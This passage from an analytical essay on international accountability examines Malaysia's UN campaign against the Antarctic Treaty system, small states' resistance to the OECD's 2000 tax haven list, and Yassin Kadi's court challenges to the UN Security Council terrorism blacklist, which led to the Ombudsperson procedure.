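| December 1985 | A fuller UN study of Antarctica | 96 | 0 | 11 |
| November 1987 | Exclude South Africa from treaty meetings | 122 | 0 | 9 |
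| November 1987 | Invite the UN Secretary-General to all treaty meetings and suspend the minerals talks | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| December 1988 | Invite the Secretary-General; negotiate any minerals rules with every country taking part | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| December 1989 | Exclude South Africa from treaty meetings | 114 | 0 | 7 |

There were no votes against because the treaty's supporters refused to vote. NZPA-Reuter's *All should benefit from Ice* reported that members including the United States and the Soviet Union answered "not participating" at the 1985 roll call. Forty-four delegations did not take part in the 1987 vote on the minerals talks.

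If the governments that ran Antarctica had voted against, they would have shown how few they were and conceded that the Assembly could properly judge the treaty. Grant and Keohane's definition of accountability requires general recognition of the right to judge. About a hundred governments thought the Assembly had this right, but those that ran Antarctica did not. Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations, so the majority could not enforce its view.

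Australia's Richard Woolcott, speaking for the treaty members in 1987, argued that consensus was the only realistic basis for handling Antarctica at the UN. A consensus rule would have given the treaty members a veto in the General Assembly as well as under the treaty.

Support for the critics then fell slightly, to 98 votes for the 1990 resolution and 94 for the 1991 resolution. Beck, in *The United Nations and Antarctica 1993*, reported that the demand to exclude South Africa ended in 1993 as that country dismantled apartheid. In December 1994 the Assembly again adopted a resolution without a vote, asking the treaty members to keep supplying information to other countries. Beck (1995), in *The United Nations and Antarctica, 1994*, doubted that this settled much, since the treaty members would still accept only a limited role for the UN. By 1999 the Assembly was discussing Antarctica every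 three years.

Meanwhile, New Zealand offered Malaysian scientists the use of Scott Base in 1996, Malaysia's cabinet approved Antarctic research in 1997, and the work began in 1999. In 2002 the treaty members invited Malaysia to observe their meeting in Warsaw. Jackson, who worked on treaty affairs for the Australian government, writes in *Malaysia attends Treaty meeting* that Malaysia was the first non-member they had ever invited. In 2004, after retiring as prime minister, Mahathir recommended that Malaysia join the treaty.

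Malaysia joined the treaty on 31 October 2011. The Star's *Malaysia accedes to Antarctic Treaty Pact* (2011) stated that the country could now take part in decision-making. However, joining did not by itself give Malaysia a vote, because the treaty also had a research test for voting.

### Openness and new voting members

The treaty parties made their first concessions in September 1983, a year after Mahathir's speech and before the Assembly had passed any resolution. Members without a vote attended the twelfth Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting (1983) in Canberra as observers. The meeting recommended that the host government send the final report to the UN Secretary-General, and the report and meeting documents to non-voting members. From the next meeting onward, delegations could publish their information papers unless a voting member objected.

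There is good evidence that the campaign influenced this meeting. The University of Tasmania's *Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting (ATCM) documents* include an Australian note, circulated in Canberra, on the UN discussion of Antarctica. But non-voting members were also asking for better treatment from inside the treaty. The same collection lists a joint statement by members that had joined later and a paper of points that Denmark raised for the observers. The reports to the UN look like a response to Malaysia, while the observer seats and shared documents were probably a response to both Malaysia's campaign and the non-voting members' requests.

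Governments could make these concessions without giving up much. A British minister told Parliament in October 1983 that the voting members had not discussed changing the treaty (Hansard, 1983). The 1983 recommendation did not formally take effect in the period the handbook covers, and as of 2001 only India had yet to approve it. Members evidently supplied some information anyway, since the UN asked them in a 1994 resolution to continue doing so.

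The treaty members were slower to admit UN officials to their meetings. In 1988, five years after the Canberra meeting, the General Assembly was still asking them to invite the Secretary-General. Chiang and colleagues also connect the treaty's permanent secretariat with Malaysia's demands, but the members had their own reasons for wanting one, having complained about the cost of hosting meetings and the lack of an archive. They agreed in principle to establish a secretariat in 1992 but didn't settle on Buenos Aires as the site until 2001.

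The number of voting members grew as well. Only Poland and West Germany had earned votes before 1983, but the handbook lists twelve more countries that earned them between 1983 and 1990, including Brazil, India and China. Malaysia's campaign does not explain the whole increase. India's first expedition landed in Antarctica on 9 January 1982, eight months before Mahathir's speech. The minerals talks also gave any country with an interest in mining a reason to get a vote before the members settled the rules.

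Malaysia's campaign more plausibly affected how readily the existing voting members admitted new ones. They accepted India only 20 months after its first landing, when its station was still temporary. Defenders of the treaty could then answer the charge that it was a rich countries' club. The Heritage Foundation's *Antarctica Should Remain Off Limits to United Nations Meddling* cited Brazil and India as proof of the treaty's openness.

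Malaysia also lost potential allies because of the new votes. Neither Brazil nor India, which had wanted a UN debate in the 1950s, voted on the 1985 resolution for a fuller UN study. China, which had gained its vote under the treaty two months earlier, abstained. Peru, which would not get one until 1989, voted in favour.

### The minerals convention and the mining ban

The closest thing to a victory for Malaysia was the end of the plan to allow mining. The voting members negotiated the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* over twelve sessions and completed it in Wellington in June 1988. Its preamble reaffirmed their own "special responsibility" for Antarctica. Nineteen countries signed the convention, but none ratified it. Australia and France turned against it in 1989, and it could not come into force without Australia because Australia claimed a large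 part of the continent.

The members then negotiated a replacement, the Protocol on Environmental Protection, between November 1990 and October 1991. It prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research and took effect in 1998.

According to Chiang and colleagues, the Malaysian scholar B. A. Hamzah sees the reversal as a sign that Malaysia's initiative had begun to produce results. Hamzah also calls it a good exit strategy for Malaysia's diplomacy. The second description fits the evidence better, because a government can use an event to leave a dispute without having caused the event.

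The timing counts against the view that Malaysia stopped the convention. The UN General Assembly (1987) voted 100 to none for a moratorium, but the treaty members finished the text about six months later. Until 1989, Malaysia had also sought a fair share in managing Antarctica's minerals rather than a mining ban. Chiang and colleagues date its turn toward environmental protection to that year, when Australia and France were also changing their positions. The ban gave Malaysia no share of any mining revenue, but it did stop the treaty members from keeping the revenue for themselves.

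Environmental groups such as Greenpeace had campaigned to protect the continent, and Australia and France could act on that demand from inside the treaty system. Malaysia may have helped by making the convention harder to defend in public. But its votes in New York had not stopped the convention, whereas a necessary member could stop it by refusing consent. Beck (1992), in *The 1991 UN session*, likewise observes that the key developments affecting Antarctica were happening away from New York.

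Critics also disliked how the ban came about. In the UN General Assembly debate of 1989, one speaker had supported a new environmental agreement on condition that the treaty's members did not write it alone. They did, and in 1991 the Assembly passed two more resolutions critical of the treaty system. The critics had largely got the policy they wanted, but they had gained no right to judge the people who made it. Until 2048, only a unanimous decision of the voting members can modify the Protocol, as YPASM's *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* explains.

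### A weak sanction and a durable rule

Malaysia relied on public reputational accountability. The treaty's preamble provided a usable standard by declaring that peaceful use of Antarctica is "in the interest of all mankind". Malaysia also obtained more information after 1983.

Malaysia's campaign put pressure on the treaty members mainly by embarrassing them, though there was also a distant possibility that the UN would create a rival system. Embarrassment was enough to get documents released, but not to make the voting members do anything that seriously reduced their power. The clearest example is the demand to exclude South Africa, which received 122 votes in 1987, more than any other demand in the table. The treaty members still did not exclude South Africa before apartheid ended.

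Every country that benefited from the voting rule had to agree to change it. In 1991, when the treaty had been in force for 30 years, any voting member could have called a conference to review it. Many commentators wrongly believed that the treaty would expire then. Instead of reviewing it, the voting members marked the anniversary by declaring it "outstandingly successful".

The research test also gave ambitious critics another way to gain power. A government that could pay for a station or an expedition had more reason to meet the rule than to fight it. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *Parties* now lists 29 voting members and 29 without a vote, so 17 countries that joined later have passed the test. A licensing body could similarly weaken its opposition by admitting the outside states with the best AI developers. That would leave fewer powerful allies for states that had no developer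 and were worried only about the danger.

Voting members also feared that a new system would revive the territorial claims. Antigua and Barbuda, one of the critics, acknowledged this fear in the UN General Assembly in 1987 but said it did not justify ignoring everyone else. That is a good argument for giving outsiders a hearing, which would not have affected the claims. Giving them votes would have been riskier, because the claimant states had accepted the treaty on terms that let each of them block any later measure, and different voting rules might have removed that protection.

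## Small states and the OECD's tax haven list

In June 2000 the OECD named 35 jurisdictions as tax havens, based on their own laws. None of them belonged to the OECD, which then had 29 members. Small states campaigned against the list, and within two years the OECD had narrowed its demands and let its first deadline for sanctions pass. Scholars disagree about how much the campaign contributed to this, because the United States turned against much of the project partway through.

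### How the OECD judged outsiders

In May 1996, ministers asked the OECD to find ways to counter "harmful tax competition". Countries with very low taxes can attract mobile business such as finance, and other countries then lose revenue or have to tax wages and spending more heavily. *The OECD's Harmful Tax Competition Initiative and the Tax Havens* (Kudrle 2008) traces the project mainly to worries in the European Union that its members were undercutting one another. That problem seemed impossible to solve unless about 40 tax havens changed their policies too.

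The OECD (1998) set out its standard in a report called *Harmful Tax Competition*. A tax haven was a place with little or no tax on income from finance and other mobile services that also met at least one of three tests:

- its tax rules, or the way it applied them, lacked transparency
- it did not effectively exchange information with foreign tax authorities
- it let foreigners set up companies that did no substantial business there

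The Forum on Harmful Tax Practices, a committee of OECD member governments, picked 47 jurisdictions to examine. It asked each one for information and invited them to consultations, and many agreed that the Forum's factual reports about them were accurate. The jurisdictions could therefore comment on the facts, but they had no vote on the criteria or the final decision.

*Lessons From the Last War on Tax Havens* (Sullivan, 2007) reports that six of the 47 jurisdictions did not meet the tax haven criteria. Six others, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, stayed off the list by promising reforms in advance. *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (OECD, 2000) listed the remaining 35. They ranged from independent states, such as the Bahamas, Panama and Liechtenstein, to dependencies of OECD members, such as Jersey and the US Virgin Islands.

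Being on this list carried no immediate penalty. Each jurisdiction had until 31 July 2001 to promise to end its harmful practices by the end of 2005. Any that did not would automatically go onto a second list, of "uncooperative" havens, and OECD members could then coordinate "defensive measures" against them. Members might tax payments to residents of an uncooperative haven, refuse tax deductions for transactions with it, or cancel their tax treaties with it. The OECD also invited members to take the second list into account when giving non-essential aid.

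Each member would decide for itself whether to use these measures. The OECD could not impose sanctions itself, so the threat depended on its largest members' willingness to carry it out.

### A different timetable for members

The listed states complained that the OECD was easier on its own members. *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* did examine members' tax systems, but on different terms.

| | OECD members | Listed jurisdictions |
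|---|---|---|
| What the OECD judged | Particular tax regimes | The jurisdiction as a whole |
| Result | 47 "potentially harmful" regimes | 35 tax havens |
| Who did the judging | Each member reviewed itself, then other members reviewed it | OECD members, using information from the jurisdiction |
| Deadline for ending harmful practices | April 2003, or the end of 2005 for taxpayers already benefiting | End of 2005 |
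| Earliest coordinated defensive measures | April 2003 | 31 July 2001 |

The charge of double standards was only partly fair. Members had an earlier main deadline for changing their laws, and the 47 regimes included some in Switzerland and Luxembourg. But a small state that made no promise could face sanctions 20 months before a member with the same practices. The OECD also postponed any conclusion about holding companies, which can receive a multinational's profits at low tax rates. It was still examining holding company regimes in 13 members, including Switzerland and Luxembourg.

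Switzerland and Luxembourg were the small states' best evidence that the OECD treated its own members more leniently. Both had abstained when the OECD approved the 1998 report, and they abstained again in 2000. Swissinfo's *OECD names and shames tax havens* noted that the list left out Switzerland, which was well known for bank secrecy, but included neighbouring Liechtenstein.

Small states could also accuse the OECD of breaking rules it had already accepted. Its founding convention commits it to promoting sound economic expansion in non-member as well as member countries, and to expanding trade on a "non-discriminatory basis".

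### A coalition of small states

The havens mostly kept their objections quiet until June 2000. They then began to organise, first at a Caribbean Community summit in July and then at a meeting of Commonwealth finance ministers in September. The Commonwealth was a natural forum, since Sullivan counts 25 of the 35 havens as current or former British colonies. The havens agreed to refuse the OECD's terms, challenge it publicly and lobby its more sympathetic members.

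The small states put their complaints directly to the OECD at a meeting in January 2001. In March they founded the International Tax and Investment Organisation as a permanent body for opposing the OECD's tax haven project.

The fullest account of the campaign is *Havens in a Storm* (2006), by the Australian political scientist Jason Sharman, who did fieldwork and interviews in 22 countries. Sharman argues that the small states, which could not match the OECD's economic power, won through reputation and rhetoric by persuading people in many countries that the organization was betraying its own values. The OECD was unusually vulnerable to this criticism because it works mainly by giving expert advice, which governments follow only if they think it is impartial.

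In 1998 the OECD wrote about "harmful tax competition", but *The 2001 Progress Report* (2001) described the aim as an environment for "free and fair tax competition". This change in language fits Sharman's account, although by then the OECD also had to satisfy a new American government that approved of tax competition.

### Lobbying in Washington

Under President Bill Clinton, the United States had helped lead the project. It co-chaired the Forum on Harmful Tax Practices for two years, and in a US Treasury press release, Secretary Lawrence Summers called the identification of havens "a crucial step". Clinton's last budget proposed American laws that resembled two of the OECD's defensive measures.

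George W. Bush became president in January 2001. In February, his Treasury Secretary, Paul O'Neill, said that parts of the project were under review, but he still supported the exchange of tax information. By then, a new lobby group, the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, was campaigning to end American support for the project. Andrew Quinlan, a former Republican congressional staffer, ran the group and worked closely with Daniel Mitchell, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation.

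The lobbyists' allies in Congress included more than the usual opponents of taxes. Members of the Congressional Black Caucus, who agreed with the Heritage Foundation on little else, wrote to O'Neill that the project threatened the "fragile economies" of nearby countries friendly to the United States.

On 10 May 2001, O'Neill said that the project was too broad and did not fit the administration's economic priorities. The United States would not support efforts to dictate any country's tax rates, according to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *US Calls For Refocusing Of OECD Initiative On The Core Element* (2001). The Irish Times' *US pulls out of OECD tax controls* described this as a complete withdrawal, although O'Neill still wanted havens to hand over information about suspected American tax evaders.

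Sharman thinks the Center for Freedom and Prosperity was pivotal in changing the administration's position. The political scientist Lukas Hakelberg gives more weight to American business and to what the Bush team already believed. His chapter *The Swift Return of Tax Competition* (2020) argues that the administration was critical of the project from the start, so the lobbyists were making a case it was already inclined to accept. The Treasury then did only part of what the lobbyists asked.

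Hakelberg's argument depends on the difference between evasion, which means illegally hiding income, and avoidance, which means using legal arrangements to pay less tax. The OECD tried to tackle evasion by individuals and avoidance by multinationals in a single project, which turned American business associations against it. *Countering Harmful Tax Practices*, another of Hakelberg's chapters, finds that the Clinton administration had already accepted a severe weakening of the rules on avoidance. The Bush administration removed the rest of those rules and kept nominal support for the rules on evasion. This result was much closer to what American multinationals wanted than to what the lobbyists wanted.

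*What Is the U.S. Position on Offshore Tax Havens?* (2001), the record of a July hearing held by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, supports this. The Center for Freedom and Prosperity opposed any exchange of information for tax purposes, even in specific cases. O'Neill told the senators that such exchange was the core of the project, but the lobbyists would have removed it first if they had been dictating policy.

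The small states' complaint about fairness still had some effect. In *Statement of Paul H. O'Neill Before the Senate Committee On Governmental Affairs*, O'Neill argued that the project would be legitimate only if it treated non-members no more harshly than comparable OECD members. All the G7 governments agreed to correct the difference in timing, including those that had no objection to the rest of the project. Washington probably caused the OECD to retreat, while the small states influenced which concessions it made.

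The United States acted somewhat like a surrogate for the small states, but it was mainly pursuing its own tax policy. It kept the demand for information, which was the demand many havens disliked most.

### What the OECD gave up

By July 2001, OECD members had agreed to three changes. They would not take coordinated measures against a haven before they could take them against a comparable member. They would no longer penalise a haven for hosting companies that did no substantial business there. They also moved the deadline for havens' promises to 30 November and later extended it to 28 February 2002, as New Zealand Inland Revenue (2001) announced.

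The OECD still demanded transparency and information on request. A tax authority that already suspected a particular person could ask a haven for details, but not for a list of all its country's citizens with accounts there. A haven could meet this standard and still charge no income tax.

The havens also won a condition known as the "Isle of Man clause". Many of them promised to exchange information only after every other listed jurisdiction and every OECD member had promised the same. The OECD called this a "level playing field". Switzerland and Luxembourg had not accepted the standard, so the havens could wait. In 2003 the condition expanded to cover competitors such as Hong Kong and Singapore. Sharman, quoted by Sullivan, concludes that the havens "were in effect not committed to anything".

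The clause turned the charge of double standards into a practical advantage, but it did not force Switzerland to change. It worked because the OECD needed information that only the havens could supply, which in Grant and Keohane's terms is closer to a negotiation constraint than to accountability.

The OECD could still report progress. Makhlouf (2002), in *The OECD List of Unco-operative Tax Havens*, announced promises from 31 jurisdictions, including six that had made theirs before the first list. The OECD had also decided that Barbados, the Maldives and Tonga did not belong on the list, which left seven of the original 35 as "uncooperative". By March 2004 the number had fallen to five, according to USINFO (2004). The OECD later admitted that it no longer intended to pursue coordinated sanctions.

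The OECD got promises of cooperation from tax havens more easily than it got information. Sullivan calculates that full information exchange between 30 OECD members and 33 cooperating havens would require 990 bilateral agreements. About 15 existed in 2007. Deposits in Cayman Islands banks, excluding those held by other banks, had roughly tripled since 1998 to about $610 billion.

Sullivan doubts that O'Neill's announcement caused most of the damage. Extending the deadline and dropping the test for real business made little practical difference, and concentrating on information may have helped a project with too many aims. He thinks the Isle of Man clause hurt the OECD more. If so, the small states deserve more credit than an account focused on Washington would give them, although it is hard to imagine the OECD accepting the clause while the United States was threatening sanctions.

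### Why the money-laundering blacklist held

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, issued its own list days before the OECD published its list. The FATF named 15 countries and territories, including Israel, the Philippines and Russia. Listing carried no formal penalty, but it effectively warned banks and brokers to be careful (Kahn, 2000, *15 Countries Named as Potential Money-Laundering Havens*).

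The FATF's list also left out Switzerland, so the FATF was open to much the same charge of favouritism as the OECD, but it kept going. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the 2001 hearing, said the list had persuaded a number of countries to strengthen their laws. Countries that had not acted were due to face the first sanctions later that year, such as requirements for banks to collect detailed information before doing business there.

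The comparison suggests that evidence of double standards was not enough to stop a blacklist. One difference was that Washington had backed the FATF under both parties. Another was that few governments wanted to defend laundering drug money, whereas low taxes were a lawful policy that the Bush administration admired.

The FATF also relied less on governments to punish the countries it listed. Offshore banks move and invest their clients' money through accounts at large banks in New York and other financial centres. A large bank can close such an account, or make it expensive to keep, without waiting for a new law.

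*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) develops this into a general explanation of how a rating or blacklist can change a government's policy. Banks and investors take the listing as a sign that a country is risky, and each has reason to expect that others will avoid it too. They restrict its access to capital, and its government tightens its laws to regain that access. Morse expects this to work if investors regard the listing body as a credible judge and the listed country competes for capital.

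Morse tests the explanation on the FATF's work against terrorist financing. The FATF took on that work after the attacks of September 2001, so the study is better evidence about later listings than about the first one. In a later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, Morse calls the process "unofficial market enforcement" because private firms do much of the punishing.

In the conference draft *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) report results that confirm earlier doubts about whether market pressure explains why governments change their laws. Their alternative explanations are preliminary. For example, a government might change its laws because its officials are embarrassed or because a larger country is pressing it in private. Either could happen without investors moving any money.

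If Morse is right, investors disciplined the outside states on behalf of the FATF, the opposite of what those states would want from the market. The states could hardly ask the same investors to punish the FATF, which has no bonds or shares for them to sell. Their best option would be to attack its credibility as a judge of risk, since investors who stopped trusting its list would have less reason to follow it.

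Markets were also less likely to enforce the OECD's list. Banks worry about handling criminal money because they may be prosecuted, but people who want to hide income may be drawn to a country because it is labelled a tax haven.

### From a seat in the Global Forum to a vote at the UN

Some havens had begun to help write the rules before the OECD dropped its broader demands. By July 2001, ten jurisdictions that had made commitments were working with OECD members on a model agreement for exchanging information. These talks developed into the Global Forum, which governments reorganised in 2009 as the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes. OECD members and non-members now take part on an equal footing and review one another's compliance, so a small state can help to assess an OECD member such as Switzerland.

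The havens gained this position just as they were losing the argument over secrecy. After the financial crisis of 2008, large economies needed revenue and threatened them again. The lobby group that had celebrated O'Neill's announcement complained in the Center for Freedom and Prosperity Foundation's *Monitoring the OECD's Campaign Against Tax Competition, Fiscal Sovereignty, and Financial Privacy* (2011) that low-tax jurisdictions had agreed, under threat of sanctions, to stop letting privacy laws protect foreign investors. The campaign of 2000 and 2001 had protected the havens for several years, but not permanently.

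Countries still disputed who should write the world's tax rules after they gained equal seats in a wider OECD-led group. In 2021, this group of more than 135 countries agreed to a 15 percent minimum tax on multinationals and to shift some taxing rights to the countries where the largest firms have their customers. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) reports that progress then stalled and that developing countries argued the OECD process still neglected their interests. In 2022, Nigeria and the other African states brought the issue to the UN General Assembly, where every member has a vote.

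The Assembly later approved terms for negotiating a UN tax convention. Only eight countries, all OECD members, voted against them: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026), the officials leading the talks had published formal drafts of three binding agreements by September 2026: a framework convention, a protocol on taxing cross-border services and a protocol on tax disputes.

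The sixth round of talks opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and runs until 10 December. Three more rounds will follow before the texts go to the General Assembly in September 2027. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports that some governments want the convention to require countries to renegotiate existing tax treaties to match it. Without this requirement, older treaties could preserve many of the rules the majority wants to replace.

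The United States has said it will reject the outcome, and objects that the talks have moved away from deciding by consensus. The Antarctic Treaty members made a similar complaint at the UN in the 1980s, when they too faced a large majority of outsiders. The majority can adopt a convention without American consent but cannot make the United States sign it. Many of the technology companies that developing countries most want to tax are American, so the protocol on services would be much weaker if the United States stayed out.

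The new majority also brings both benefits and risks for the havens. Of the 35 jurisdictions on the OECD's list, 22 are UN members and 13, including Jersey and the British Virgin Islands, are not. The African states that began the UN process want to stop money from leaving for tax havens. Bajpai reports that lower-income countries lose $47 billion a year to tax abuse, equal to 49 percent of their public health budgets. A Caribbean haven and an African finance ministry could both object to rules written by the OECD, but a convention that satisfied the ministry might require more of the haven than the OECD did in 2002.

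## Court challenges to the Security Council's terrorism blacklist

Malaysia and the tax havens mostly argued their cases in political forums, but Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN Security Council's terrorism blacklist, went to court. He could not sue the Council itself. Keohane noted that not even the International Court of Justice reviews the Council's acts. Kadi instead sued the European Union, which had frozen his money to carry out the Council's decision. The litigation lasted more than a decade, during which the Council gave people on the blacklist an independent reviewer.

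### How the committee added a name

In October 1999, the Council adopted Resolution 1267, which imposed sanctions on the Taliban for refusing to hand over Osama bin Laden. It also set up a committee of its fifteen members to run the sanctions. The 1267 committee put the first person on its list, the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, in April 2000. The Council extended the sanctions to bin Laden and al-Qaida that December, and the list grew quickly after the attacks of September 2001.

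A government proposed a name, often on the basis of intelligence it would not publish, and the name went onto the list unless another committee member objected. In the early years members had 48 hours to object. Every UN member then had to freeze the person's assets and, from 2002, bar them from entering or crossing its territory. Removing a name required consensus, so any one of the committee's fifteen members could block the removal.

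The committee, a group of diplomats who met in private, gave nobody a hearing, and individuals had no legal standing before it. Biersteker and van den Herik (2026), in *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions*, explain how this came about. Broad sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s had hurt the whole population, so governments looked for a way to punish only the people responsible. Officials assumed the targets would be politically prominent. A senior UN official told Biersteker and van den Herik that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset".

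Sweden, which had no seat on the Council, was the first government to run into the problem. In November 2001 the committee listed three Swedish citizens of Somali origin because of their links to Al Barakaat, a money-transfer network. Sweden lobbied the United States, which had proposed the names, and two of the three came off the list in August 2002. That year the committee made this kind of diplomacy its official procedure. A listed person could ask their own government to take up the case with the government that had proposed the listing, but the procedure did not help anyone whose government was unwilling to do so.

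Sweden was a UN member, like almost every state that had to enforce the list, whereas Malaysia was excluded from the Antarctic Treaty. Sweden had agreed in the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, helped to elect the Council's ten temporary members and could stand for a seat itself. Such states were outsiders only in that they had no vote when the committee acted. Individuals and companies brought the court cases, usually against governments, which had frozen the money. The cases are therefore better evidence of what courts can do to an international body's decisions than of what a government can win by suing.

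### Kadi's case in the EU courts

The committee listed Kadi in October 2001. The EU copied the committee's list into a regulation, and banks across the EU froze his funds. Kadi asked the EU courts to annul the regulation as it applied to him, because nobody had heard his side or shown him the evidence.

He lost at first. On 21 September 2005, the Court of First Instance ruled that it had almost no power to review the regulation (Statewatch, 2012). The UN Charter bound EU countries to obey the Council, so judging the regulation would have meant judging the Council's resolution too. The only exception was for *jus cogens*, the small set of rules, such as the ban on torture, that no state may set aside, and the court found no breach of them.

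Kadi appealed, and on 3 September 2008 the higher court ruled in his favour. The press release for the judgment, the European Court of Justice's *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008), announced that EU courts could review the measures the EU used to give effect to Security Council resolutions. The reasoning depended on treating the resolution and the regulation as separate legal acts, although they had the same content:

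1. The resolution belonged to international law, and the Court claimed no power over it.
2. The regulation was an act of the EU's own institutions, which must respect fundamental rights in everything they do. No international agreement could release them from that duty.
3. The UN Charter requires states to carry out the Council's decisions but lets them choose how to do so within their own legal systems. It therefore did not prevent a court from reviewing the regulation.
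4. Annulling the regulation would leave the resolution as binding in international law as before.

The European Court of Justice also considered whether the UN's own procedure protected listed people well enough that EU judges need not intervene. It decided that the procedure did not, because this was still essentially diplomacy between governments. The court found that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to be heard and to effective judicial review, and had restricted his property rights without giving him a proper chance to object.

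Treating the EU regulation as separate from the Security Council resolution can look artificial, because the EU had no discretion over which names to copy and its members could not have fully carried out the resolution without the regulation. The lower court was right about that, but its approach seems worse because it would have let governments avoid almost any constitutional limit by first agreeing on a measure at the UN.

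The Court kept Kadi's money frozen for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The EU sent him a summary of the committee's reasons, considered his comments and listed him again. It could do this because the Court had objected only to how the EU had treated him. Tridimas (2009) notes in *Terrorism and the ECJ* that the same judgment confirmed the EU's power to impose economic sanctions on individuals.

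Kadi sued again and won in the lower court in 2010. EU institutions and the United Kingdom appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed their appeals on 18 July 2013. By then the UN had taken him off its list, but the judgment settled that EU judges must check that at least one reason for a listing has a sufficiently solid factual basis. Authorities may keep secret evidence from the listed person if security requires it, but the judges can rely only on material they have seen. Most of the allegations against Kadi were specific enough, but the EU had produced no evidence to support them against his detailed denials.

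### Two judgments against Switzerland

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, reached similar results by more cautious reasoning. *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012) concerned an elderly businessman who lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. Because Switzerland applied the UN travel ban, he could hardly leave the enclave for about six years, although Swiss prosecutors had closed their investigation of him in 2005 without bringing charges. The court found that Switzerland had some freedom in how it applied the ban but had not used it to protect his private and family life, and that he had no effective remedy. This reasoning let the court avoid deciding whether human rights law or the Council's resolutions should prevail.

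*Al-Dulimi and Montana Management v. Switzerland* (2016) concerned a different UN list, of people connected with Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq. Switzerland had frozen the applicants' assets and planned to confiscate them, and its courts had refused to examine whether the applicants belonged on the list. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that the Council's resolution did not expressly forbid courts to review a listing, so Swiss courts should have made sure that this one was not arbitrary. This is a weaker test than the one in Kadi's second case, and the Council could try to avoid it by expressly prohibiting review in a future resolution.

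Switzerland lost both cases because it had followed the Council's decisions too strictly. It had no seat on the Council when it took these measures, so it had to defend in court decisions it had not made.

### From no procedure to an Ombudsperson

The Council changed the procedure for leaving the terrorism list in four steps.

| Year | What a listed person could do | What removal required |
|---|---|---|
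| 2000 | Nothing | No procedure existed |
| 2002 | Ask their own government to approach the government that proposed the listing | Consensus in the committee |
| 2006 | Write to the Focal Point, a UN office that forwarded requests to the committee | Consensus in the committee |
| 2009 | Apply to the Ombudsperson, who investigated and reported to the committee | Consensus in the committee |
| 2011 | Apply to the Ombudsperson | If the Ombudsperson recommended removal, the name came off unless all fifteen members agreed to keep it |

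The Focal Point assessed only whether a repeat request contained new information. The Ombudsperson can question the applicant, ask governments for evidence and do independent research. The first Ombudsperson, the Canadian lawyer Kimberly Prost, proposed the changes that led to the 2011 rule.

Before that rule, one government could keep a person on the list by refusing to agree to a removal. Under the rule, one government that accepts the Ombudsperson's recommendation can prevent the other fourteen from rejecting it in the committee. A committee member can still refer a case to the Council, where the permanent members have vetoes, but the Council has never overturned a recommendation, according to Biersteker and van den Herik.

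The case of Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman on the list, shows how the procedure works. The Ombudsperson sent his application to the committee on 28 December 2023 and spent six months gathering information, then another four talking to those involved and writing a report. The committee heard the report on 23 December 2024. Dumont came off the list on 21 February 2025, nearly 14 months after the process began.

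By 28 March 2025, the Ombudsperson had accepted 112 applications, according to the Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The committee had decided 105 of them after a full review, granting 72 and refusing 33. As a result, 67 people and 28 organisations came off the list. Kadi's 2008 court victory had left his money frozen, but the new procedure got him off the UN list in 2012.

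A success rate of more than two-thirds suggests that the review is genuine, although people with strong cases may be more likely to apply. The Ombudsperson considers whether there is a good reason to keep someone on the list now, so the rate does not prove that the committee was wrong to list those 67 people originally. Someone who supported al-Qaida in 2001 can come off the list after cutting all ties with it.

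Governments outside the committee also gained a small role in the process. Those that give the Ombudsperson information about a case receive the final report. They may attend its presentation to the committee and comment on it, but they cannot stay for the committee's discussion.

### The like-minded states

Much of the diplomatic pressure for these changes came from the Group of Like-Minded States on Targeted Sanctions, which has campaigned since 2005. Its thirteen members are Chile, Costa Rica and eleven European countries, including Germany, Sweden and Switzerland. None has a permanent seat on the Council. Several had helped design targeted sanctions, so the Council could hardly dismiss them as opponents of the policy.

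The Group of Like-Minded States on Targeted Sanctions could also present its complaint as concern for the sanctions. Its *Fair and clear procedures for a more effective UN sanctions system* (2018) warned that, as long as courts found the procedures unfair, national authorities "may find themselves legally unable to implement those sanctions fully". The group had given almost the same warning in its 2015 proposal. The warning was more effective than a threat to disobey. A government that refused to enforce the list would have broken the UN Charter, and the Council could have pressed it to change its mind. Pressing a government whose own courts had barred it from enforcing the list would have achieved much less.

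The group's 2012 proposals included letting some listings expire after 36 months and showing accused people the evidence against them, according to the Charity & Security Network. The Council has not accepted automatic expiry, and applicants receive only a redacted version of the Ombudsperson's confidential reports.

Members of the group could also win temporary seats on the Council and argue their case there. Biersteker and van den Herik (2025), in an earlier briefing paper with the same title as their article, describe how Switzerland used its term in 2023 and 2024 to support better procedures for the other sanctions lists. States excluded from the Antarctic Treaty's voting group or the OECD had no similar temporary seats available to them.

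### Did the Council only want to protect its sanctions?

The record gives a good deal of support to the sceptical view that the Council never accepted any duty to treat people fairly, and did only what was needed to keep Europe enforcing the list. The Council created the Ombudsperson 15 months after the 2008 judgment, and only for the 1267 list. That list was the subject of 18 of the 19 lawsuits over UN listings that courts had concluded by the time the office opened in 2010. Biersteker and van den Herik confirm that limiting the office to this list was partly meant to deal with the vast majority of the lawsuits. The limit was also meant to cover the largest group of listed people and to keep the Ombudsperson out of negotiations over armed conflicts.

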